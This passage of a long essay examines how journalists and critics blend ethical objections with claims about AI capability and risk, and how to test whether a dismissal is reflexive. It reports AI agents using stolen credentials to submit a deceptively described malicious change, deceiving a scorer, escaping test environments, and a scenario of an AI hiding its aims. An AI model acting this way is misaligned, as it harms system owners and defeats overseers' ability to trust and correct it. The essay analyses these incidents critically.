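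Wijk and colleagues came across the same problem in their own investigation. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-sounding description. The AI system summarising the records did not make clear that this was deceptive, and the investigators thought its summary was substantially misleading.

Engineers need words such as "tried", "hid" and "worked around" to decide what to repair. If the agents had been looking for an answer key, OpenAI could have concentrated on keeping answers secret. Since they were trying to deceive a scorer, it also needs to remove impossible tasks and find out why its models will do almost anything to avoid a failing mark. "The software malfunctioned" would fit both explanations. The words don't imply feelings, and Futrelle describes the agents' apparent excitement while adding that they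 can't feel any.

Under international rules, air accident investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability, which other proceedings can do. An investigator can therefore write that the pilot ignored a warning without excusing the airline that trained him. A report on an AI agent could similarly record that the agent ignored its instructions, and name the company that wrote the instructions, trained the agent and left it able to reach someone else's computers.

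## How news coverage mixes ethical and factual claims

Most people hear about incidents like the Hugging Face attack from journalists, who have a few hundred words to explain what happened, who was to blame and what might happen next. They often quote the same expert on all three, though a computer scientist who knows exactly how an AI system got out of a test may have no special insight into who deserves the blame.

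Sometimes a single phrase contains both kinds of claim. The Irish Times repeats Alex Hanna's dismissal of language models as "a racist pile of linear algebra", which a New Yorker profile of Anthropic had quoted. "Racist" is a moral charge, which people can check against what the models write. "Pile of linear algebra" describes their mathematics in a way that makes the models sound weak. A reader who agrees that the models are racist may also accept that they are weak, although a biased system can be very capable.

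Journalists also have to introduce people in a word or two. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* describes Marcus as a "critic/skeptic of AI". Futurism calls him a "prominent AI critic" before reporting his view that AI won't take anyone's job soon. That view is a claim about what AI can do, and someone who loved AI could share it, but the label "critic" makes it sound like a complaint.

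Jacob Coxon is also a critic of AI, but he expects it to become superhuman soon. Readers can infer from the word "critic" that both men disapprove of something, but not that they disagree about how powerful AI is. "Booster" is just as vague, since it can mean someone who expects AI to transform every field or someone who wants companies to build it faster. Coxon expects AI to transform every field but opposes building it faster.

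### Answering a prediction with a motive

After Coxon resigned in September 2026, several columnists responded to his prediction by explaining who would profit from it. The subheading of O'Connell's *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) is about the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". Ball's essay has a headline denying that AI will kill everyone and a subheading calling the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Columnists are entitled to write about motives, and Ball gives other reasons for his view, but people who read only the headlines and subheadings learn very little about whether the prediction is true.

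Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, criticises the press for telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He says this is false, and that the technology industry "convinced the press to hyperventilate". But he also thinks that rushed adoption of AI could kill people on a large scale, so his disagreement with the people he mocks is smaller than his tone suggests.

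Reporters who want to be fair usually look for an opposing view. For CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), David Pogue interviewed three AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, about the risks of AI that teaches itself to become smarter. He also asked Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI programme, whether people should take the recent warnings seriously. This arrangement is reasonable because all four were discussing the same danger.

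Quoting two sides for balance misleads readers when the sides are answering different questions. Suppose a school district reports that its marking software agrees with experienced teachers 95% of the time, and the reporter then quotes a parent who says it is degrading for children to write essays for a machine. Both may be right, but readers may conclude that the parent is disputing the 95% figure. To test that figure, the reporter would have to ask someone who had compared the software's marks with the teachers'.

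### One article, sorted

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) is an Associated Press story about Coxon's resignation. It is a careful report that attributes claims to the people who made them, and the reporter asked Coxon and both companies for comment. The table paraphrases and sorts ten of its statements. "Ethical" here includes any claim about what people ought to do, even if it depends on how dangerous AI is.

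| Statement | Kind | Support in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into real computer systems | Capability | Strong: both companies announced it |
| Progress in AI is not slowing down (Coxon) | Capability | Coxon's word |
| Models could go rogue and do more harmful things | Propensity | Weak: the break-ins, without the models' instructions |
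| AI will soon be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight (Coxon) | Prediction | Coxon's word |
| AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade (some developers, according to Coxon) | Prediction | Two Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon's post |
| The companies care more about winning than about safety (Coxon) | Motive | Some: he worked at both, but Anthropic says it is acting to put safety before speed |
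| Companies warn of disaster to make their products seem all-powerful (sceptics) | Motive | Weak: both are preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Coxon's warning is not a marketing stunt (Coxon) | Motive | Some: he resigned |
| The companies are gambling with people's lives (Coxon) | Ethical | Depends on the predictions |
| Governments should pause AI development (Bernie Sanders) | Ethical | Depends on the predictions |

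Only the statement about the break-ins has strong support, and even there the article leaves out that the companies were testing the models' hacking skills. Readers would need to know this to judge what the models tend to do when left alone. The two ethical claims would be easy to defend if the predictions were true, but the article contains no test result or expert analysis to help readers judge whether they are.

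When the article turns to doubts about the warnings, it shifts from discussing danger to discussing motives. Sceptics suspect the companies of promoting their products, and Coxon denies doing so. Readers could follow this exchange without learning anything more about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

Sanders blurs the difference between a belief and a fact when he says that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". The developers have said that they believe this, but the word "admit" implies that it is true.

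The headline makes a worse mistake by saying that Coxon quit "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". According to the article, the three years covered both companies, and he spent only four months of them at Anthropic. The article doesn't describe anything alarming that he saw there. His interview with Mills suggests that he was alarmed mainly by what he thought would happen next, which the headline presents as something he had already seen.

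### Repeating insiders' probabilities

Journalists can also be too trusting. *"AI could kill us by decade-end"* (2026), an AFP story published by The New Indian Express, had a headline saying that a safety executive "backs claim", referring to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away. Hubinger confirmed that they believe this could happen, then gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next ten years. The headline left out that Coxon was describing other people's beliefs, and made Hubinger seem to endorse a date he hadn't given.

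In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) objects to how television presented Coxon. Marcus writes that some of Coxon's claims are true, some are speculative, and some fall outside his expertise, but the media "too rarely distinguishes" between these. Marcus thinks Coxon is a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, since Coxon worked at both, and defends him against false stories about his career. But Marcus sees much less reason to trust AI researchers on how the rest of the world works. Even a superintelligent machine that wanted power would need some way to kill every human, and Marcus says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction explain well how it would do this.

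This is fair to ask of anyone who gives a probability of extinction. Hubinger's figure depends on whether AI will become capable enough, whether it will turn against people, and whether people will fail to stop it. Working at Anthropic should help him judge the first two more than the third.

Marcus is less careful about evidence when he discusses the warnings' effects. He says venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone predicts that AI will kill everyone. This is the sales-pitch argument again, but the growth in investment has simpler explanations.

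Jones, too, complained that journalists seldom asked for evidence. They could have asked Hubinger whether his 10% assumed that governments would do nothing, and what result in the coming year would make him halve it. Even if his answers had been poor, readers would have known how much weight to give the number. Ars Technica had to retract an article because it contained invented quotations, but accurate quotation isn't enough, because a reporter can quote a probability accurately without finding out whether any evidence supports it.

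The columnist Hugh Linehan was also dissatisfied with the coverage. The subheading of his *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) says the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". An earlier column in The Irish Times blamed business and technology journalists for following the hype, and cultural commentators for trying to debunk it without learning much about the technology. The column calls the commentators' worries about jobs, corporate power and the environment "fully justified", but their scepticism "incurious". A reporter who repeats Hubinger's 10% without asking how he arrived at it would also be incurious.

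### What content analyses have counted

A few bad headlines don't show how often journalists mix ethical and factual claims. Researchers have sorted large collections of news articles about AI, but none of the studies described here gives separate shares for ethical objections, capability claims and risk claims.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) sorted articles by the lesson a reader might draw from them. Two language models wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to two or three keywords. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to list the harms in each article and sort them into seven kinds of risk. The same researchers had used different categories in their earlier study of 27 countries.

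| Study | Articles | Categories | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 about AI, from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East | "Caution" and "innovation" | The two together made up about half of the collection |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 that reported harms | Seven kinds of risk | In the United States: social, economic and environmental harm 37.3%; misuse 31.1%; discrimination and toxic content 20.2%; safety, failures and limitations 20.0% |
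| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 that reported harms | Six kinds of risk, after dropping the unreliable ones | Harm to society 50.6%; legal harm 32.9%; existential risk 7.2% |

All three collections run from January 2022 to September or October 2024, so they do not include the arguments of 2026. An article can also fall into more than one of Allaham and colleagues' categories.

Piper and Pearman's "caution" category combines risk, responsibility, ethics, regulation and harm. An article about a company taking a novelist's books without permission would count as caution, and so would one about AI crashing the power grid. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere. But North American newspapers' coverage of other subjects was negative too. About 33% of their AI articles were negative in tone, compared with 41% of articles from the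 same search that weren't mainly about AI.

After Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in caution shrank to 5 points. They conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting. The adjustment probably removes too much of the gap, since an article about a dangerous AI system is negative partly because the system is dangerous.

The six-country study's category for safety, failures and limitations includes both AI that can't do its job and AI with dangerous abilities, so the American figure of 20% could rise because journalists thought AI was weak or because they thought it was strong. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about weaknesses, such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control. This fits the charge that the left underestimates AI, but Allaham and colleagues only give examples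 of the difference and don't count how often it occurs.

A 27-country study came closest to separating ethics from ability. Two of its researchers sorted 1,060 one-sentence summaries of harms by hand, with different categories for ethical risks and performance risks. They agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The language model that sorted the rest didn't match them reliably enough, so the study left out both categories when it reported shares for the whole collection. People can evidently tell the two kinds of risk apart in short summaries, though newspaper paragraphs would be harder to sort.

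*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that sentences about danger and risk took up a larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release, but such sentences may concern an artist's income or the survival of humanity. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with people who work in AI. It distinguishes arguments about how developers make AI, what kind of mind it has, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. This separates morality from questions of fact, but "mind" is not the same as capability, since a person can regard AI as a mindless tool and still think it could bring down a bank.

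To measure how news coverage mixes ethical and factual claims, researchers would need to classify individual statements rather than whole articles. For each statement, they would record who made it, what evidence the article gave, and whether it was about ethics, capability, propensity, motive or the future. They would also need to include articles that report no harm, since those contain many of the claims that AI works.

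Researchers could check whether ethical objections and doubts about ability appear together more often than chance would predict. Suppose 400 of 1,000 articles contain an ethical objection and 300 contain a claim that AI doesn't work. If the two were unrelated, about 120 articles would contain both. If 240 did, the two would appear together twice as often as expected. That wouldn't show that one claim had caused the other, because a newspaper might interview people who hold both views.

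### What readers take away

Allaham and colleagues cite older research in both of their studies showing that news coverage influences public opinion. In the 27-country study, they add that this matters especially for new technologies, which most people have little experience of. But neither study tested how coverage affects readers, and the experiments that have done so presented each topic separately. Hoes and Gilardi, for instance, gave each group headlines about only one topic (extinction, present harms or benefits).

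The best indirect evidence comes from Liu and Ditto's essays on capital punishment, whose purely moral arguments changed readers' factual beliefs. A column arguing that AI is theft might similarly make readers think AI works badly, even if the columnist never discussed how well it works. If so, separating ethical claims from factual ones in an article wouldn't be enough to stop readers from mixing them.

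An experiment could test this with three versions of one story about the marking software. One group would read only that the software agrees with teachers 95% of the time, a second would also read the parent's objection, and a third would read both, plus a sentence explaining that the parent doesn't dispute the figure. Everyone would then estimate how many of the next 100 essays the software would mark as a teacher would. If the second group's estimate was lower than the first's, the objection would have changed a factual belief it had no bearing on. If the third group's estimate matched the first's, the added sentence would have prevented that change.

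## Testing whether a dismissal is reflexive

A dismissal is reflexive if it would have come whatever the evidence, so proving the charge means knowing what somebody would have said if the evidence had been different. Nobody can observe that directly. But people who write about AI for years leave a record of what they said before and after the evidence changed, and a reader can ask four questions about it:

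1. Does the critic say what would change their mind?
2. If that has happened, did their view move?
3. Do they hold claims they welcome to the same standard?
4. Do they reply to the evidence, or only to the speaker?

A bad answer to one of these questions proves little. Bender's "in principle" claim about meaning, for example, fails the first question but isn't unreasonable. A critic whose prediction fails may have other reasons for keeping their view, and someone who sneers at a speaker may also have read the evidence.

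The test also depends on which warnings the critic has rejected. Suppose a fair-minded sceptic rejects 30% of warnings that rest on good evidence and 90% of those that rest on poor evidence, while a reflexive one rejects 90% of both. Each rejection of a well-supported warning then favours reflex by a likelihood ratio of three to one, and three unrelated rejections favour it by 27 to one. Rejecting a poorly supported warning is not evidence either way, because both kinds of sceptic do so equally often, so a collection of someone's rude remarks about silly predictions does not show that they dismiss warnings reflexively.

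A doubter can also notice that they have never looked into the question. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that until recently he worried about climate change instead of AI. He knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. When another mathematician asked him to advise a new AI safety institute, he agreed because he wanted to find out how worried he should be.

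### Steven Pinker's forecasts

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) with a list of predictions Pinker had already made.

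Pinker mainly argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander says this view has led Pinker to expect too little of AI since 2019, when GPT-2 was the best-known language model.

In 2022 Alexander and Pinker both joined an argument about whether larger models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander thought they would, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also took part, recalls in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-4 could add the trophies. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that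 chatbots couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." METR has since found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, doubling about every seven months.

Pinker deserves some credit for making predictions that could fail. The ones that did fail should make him less confident in any argument for safety that depends on AI remaining limited. In September 2026 he still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. His failed predictions don't oblige him to drop that view, because a very capable AI might have no tendency to harm anyone.

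Alexander says that Pinker attacks people instead of arguments, for example by promoting the idea that they fear AI because they are male. Pinker denies that he has ever attacked Alexander, and says that criticising an idea is different from criticising a person. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him doing both. He criticises the reasoning when he objects that discussions of the danger ignore evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology, and that they pile one dubious assumption on another. But he also says that the people involved share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the effective altruism movement, which mixes an objection to their reasoning with one to their associations. Alexander criticises Pinker personally too. He calls Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and promises to impugn his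 honour, though he says he will answer the arguments first.

Pinker's second reply came in November. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes Alexander's estimates that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter to both men, reports that Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points". The complaint is fair, because nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases. But "preposterous" is also a very low estimate, and it is harder to check because it has no number attached.

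Robbins notes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker therefore doesn't dismiss every risk. He has repeatedly misjudged the technology, always by underestimating it, which suggests a bias but doesn't show that no evidence could change his mind.

### Gary Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus had already made the kind of bet Pinker recommends. On 30 December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, which *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out in detail. An AI would have to follow the plot of a new film, master almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without inventing cases and turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Harder tasks included writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, both "with little or no human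 involvement".

If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's. For the bet to be worthwhile, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning and Marcus only 9%, so we can infer little about Marcus's confidence from his taking it. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* give him an 83% chance of winning. The bet is useful because both men agreed in advance that AI doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

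Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on 2 September that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That is hard to defend for the video games. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published eight days later, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the test's standard software, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. These scores are far from zero, though they may not satisfy the bet's judges because the environments are simpler than most commercial games.

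The same report supports Marcus on another point. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. Marcus's list may be harsh, but other people can use it to check whether he is wrong.

In November an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it didn't mean that AGI had arrived, because Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had guided Claude for months. The bet had ruled out extensive human help almost two years earlier, so Marcus didn't invent this requirement in response to the proof. He also claims that current AI could not have found the proof alone, but this is a guess, which he marks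 with "as far as I can tell".

Marcus had been similarly cautious in October, when OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) said the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a trick that worked only in mathematics. He listed what he would need to know, including how often the system failed and how OpenAI had trained it, which suggests he had not made up his mind.

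Marcus doesn't dismiss the risks of AI. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he responded to news of misbehaving agents at Anthropic by comparing them to cars with defective brakes. Coming after similar incidents at OpenAI, the new ones convinced him that nobody could trust the current generation of agents. Marcus doubts that machines are trying to take over the world, but he expects them to become superintelligent eventually.

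Marcus's weakness is that he tracks other people's predictions more strictly than his own. He complains that Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, then quietly moved a similar prediction to the end of 2027. The complaint is justified, but a reader could fairly ask Marcus to check his own claims just as strictly, including his 2024 claim that nobody had robustly solved GPT-3's broad weaknesses.

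### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the speed of AI's effects more than the abilities of the models. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025) compares AI to electricity. Factory owners needed about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because hospitals, courts and companies also change slowly, however fast the models improve.

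Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents can object that this theory is too easy to protect from refutation. A new proof or a higher test score hardly affects it, and nobody can refute a forecast about decades within a few years. But Narayanan and Kapoor also made two narrower predictions, that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

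Recent evidence challenges the prediction about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is only a mild sacrifice, and donors may be glad they gave, so Narayanan and Kapoor could say that their prediction concerned something worse, but they would then need to specify what.

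They have also answered the charge that nothing could change their minds. In a guide to the essay in September 2025, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a joint statement with some of the people who wrote "AI 2027", a well-known scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, which would not be normal if it were built and put to use in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably behave as intended. Their scepticism is not reflexive, because they named the development that would defeat their theory, in a document they wrote with their opponents.

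### How wrong careful forecasters were

A failed forecast counts against a sceptic only if a fair-minded person would have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute has evidence on this from a 2022 tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) later compared their forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability they had given to AI performing as well as it did.

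| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected an AI to win the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's model won it in July 2025. Neither group had a column to defend, and many of the forecasters were trying to win a prize for accuracy, yet on average the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a chance of less than 10%. Pinker's mistakes are therefore evidence that he extrapolated badly, as most people did, but only weak evidence that he dislikes what the answer would imply.

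The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on the near-term questions that had come due and how likely they thought extinction was. A reader therefore can't use the table to tell whether the sceptics or the worriers are right about the end of the century.

The institute now runs a larger panel, launched in late 2025 with 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. Their median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. They thought it 60% likely that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved two of them in the autumn of 2026. In November, one week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to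 a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The same questions for people who warn

Reflexive alarm would mean accepting every warning, however weak the evidence. "AI 2027", which Alexander and four others published in April 2025, is a good place to look for it because it gives dates. In one of its two endings, an AI hides its aims until it no longer needs people, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

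Pinker pointed out in November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away. But AI 2027 gave that year as its writers' "modal (most likely) year", and their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and less in each later year. The most likely single year is then 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year, and the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. The year was also the writers' guess for when AI would be able to do its own research, and the killing comes later. Still, they chose a title with a single year in it, and readers could easily take that year as the forecast.

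They have since responded to evidence by publicly revising their dates when progress was slower than they expected. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Readers of the group's blog, AI Futures, later updated that figure themselves. At that pace, an event due at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would take about 51 months and arrive in the middle of 2029. This is only a rough guide, since the scenario speeds up once AI starts to do research. They had already released a new model in December 2025 that put the full automation of programming roughly three years later than the old one.

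Other AI forecasts have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows twelve prominent ones. Of the five settled by August 2026, only the forecast of an Olympiad gold had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes older examples. In 1965 I. J. Good, who first described how a machine might improve itself until it far surpassed people, thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine as intelligent as an average person within three to eight years.

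Most of these predictions promised progress rather than warned of danger. Neither list can show how often forecasters are wrong, since one covers only the most prominent claims and the other leaves out the successes. They do show that experts regularly give dates that are too early, though some are only slightly early. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that gave an OpenAI model a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and OpenAI released a solution to one in September 2026.

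Academic writing about AI and extinction has its own problems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 188 different publications, and discarded those that didn't focus on existential risk or fell short in other ways. At least two of them read each remaining paper. Several papers built the conclusion into their definitions. One defined an intelligent machine as sentient, and another assumed that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality, though warnings about hacking agents don't depend on such assumptions.

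The review is a good reason not to trust a warning just because a journal published it. It is a weaker guide to the best arguments for concern, because Bareis and colleagues excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they say dominate the debate. Their search also came before the incidents of 2026.

They don't always meet the standard they set for others. They write that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen has compared believers in that risk to a cult, and Vance opened a 2025 speech in Paris by saying he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. They also say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. If that were true, it would count against confident dismissal as much as confident warning.

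Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, does name evidence in advance. He describes the Riemann hypothesis as the result that people had singled out over three decades as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Now that AI has proved it, he thinks the methods will carry over to anything a computer can test, including making AI better at making AI. This is a reasonable inference, but if the proof raises his estimate of the danger, each year without a proof should have lowered it a little, and a reader should ask whether it did.

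Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, offers evidence against the idea that only people with something to sell are worried about AI. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is a good answer to the accusation about motives, but it is less useful as evidence of danger because the same profession made many of the failed forecasts in the archive.

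### Which sceptical claims have held up

Results from November 2026 support the sceptics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did.

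*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. The result is evidence against warnings about secret manipulation, but not against the claim that AI is persuasive.

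| Sceptical claim | Recent evidence | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores overstate how well AI does real work | Epoch AI's six models | Supported |
| Chatbots won't secretly transform political opinion | One point in eight weeks | Supported for one policy |
| AI changes the economy slowly | American productivity estimates from August 2026 | Supported so far |
| Larger language models will go on failing at simple sums | GPT-4 and later models | Refuted |
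| AI can't discover anything new | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Refuted |
| Agents don't attack real systems unless a person tells them to | The attack on Hugging Face | Refuted |

Marcus cites the productivity estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco as a sign that AI has hardly affected the economy, since labour and capital produced much better growth in the dot-com years. The estimates can't show whether the gains are absent or late, and Narayanan and Kapoor's example of electric motors is a reminder that both are possible.

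The Riemann proof is about as well checked as a proof can be. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it runs to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day. Alpöge's part in it is relevant to claims about what AI can do alone, but it doesn't support the claim that AI only copies.

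The supported claims mostly concern what AI does in ordinary jobs and conversations, and the refuted ones concern what it can do at its best. A sceptic looking at an office and a believer looking at a mathematics department can therefore both report accurately and still disagree. Whether typical or best performance matters more depends on the danger. AI that does most jobs badly won't replace a workforce, but a hacking agent may need to succeed only once to cause harm.

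### The objection to the word "denialism"

Critics of AI have a good complaint about the word "denialism". Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* objects that calling people denialists lets others avoid answering them. The article responds to an essay by Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company. He argued that society was in denial, the first stage of grief, because people feared losing their mental supremacy to machines. According to the article, Rosenberg named none of the people he said were in denial.

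Rosenberg's diagnosis addresses the speaker instead of the evidence, which is the subject of the fourth question. Some of the views he listed, such as the claim that progress in AI had hit a wall, turned out to be wrong. But people who held them could have misread the available evidence, as the superforecasters did, without grieving. Mind Matters accepts that "denialism" would fit a person who said that AI systems never improve. The publisher is part of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design and has its own reasons to insist that human minds are exceptional, but that doesn't weaken the argument about the word.

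People who worry about AI risk also have an insulting label applied to them. Marcus and Pinker both write about "doomers", a word that groups someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% with someone who thinks it nearly certain, and suggests a temperament instead of an argument. Aaronson (2026) mocked the sceptics' favourite label for language models in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but several readers took it literally and scolded him for demeaning the machines.

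Labels can harm the people who use them. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) describes meetings about AI risk where people apologise for sounding sceptical before they raise a doubt, and seem to gain credibility by doing so. He thinks the people at these meetings are sincere and well-meaning. But if doubters have to apologise before they speak, some will stay silent, and the group will hear fewer objections that might reveal its mistakes.

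Salvaggio complains that the field trusts anecdotes over studies, then says that his own view is "anchored in personal experience, too", as an artist who explores AI's glitches and finds the machine "hopelessly stupid". Because he looks for glitches, his experience probably overrepresents them. Calling him a denier would miss both this weakness and his stronger point, that one of the greatest dangers is people trusting brittle systems because they believe superhuman ones are only a few years away. Epoch AI's results give that warning some support, regardless of how Salvaggio would have responded to different results.

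## Separating ethical objections from capability objections in practice

People who resent being called "deniers" or "doomers" could all ask their opponents to say exactly which claim is in dispute. Most objections to AI contain several, and a reader can sort them in four steps:

1. Rewrite the objection as separate claims, so that each could be true even if the others were false.
2. Label each claim as ethical, about what AI can do, about what it tends to do, about a risk, or about something else, such as money or water.
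3. Apply the *counterfactual test* in both directions. Suppose that somebody repaired the ethical fault, and ask whether the factual claims would change. Then suppose that AI became twice as capable, and ask whether the ethical claims would change.
4. Look for evidence on each claim.

The person who made the objection can best say how they would answer in step 3, although people often misjudge what would change their minds. Anyone can work out what a consistent answer would be.

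### A complaint about water

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre, and a resident says at a public meeting, "They'll drain our reservoir so a chatbot can write bad poems, and this talk of AI escaping is nonsense." The table lists the five claims in this complaint, with the consistent answers to the counterfactual test.

| Claim | Kind | If the data centre used no water | If AI were twice as capable |
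|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre will use a lot of the town's water | Factual, but not about ability | False | Unchanged |
| Residents will run short or pay more for water | Factual, but not about ability | False | Unchanged |
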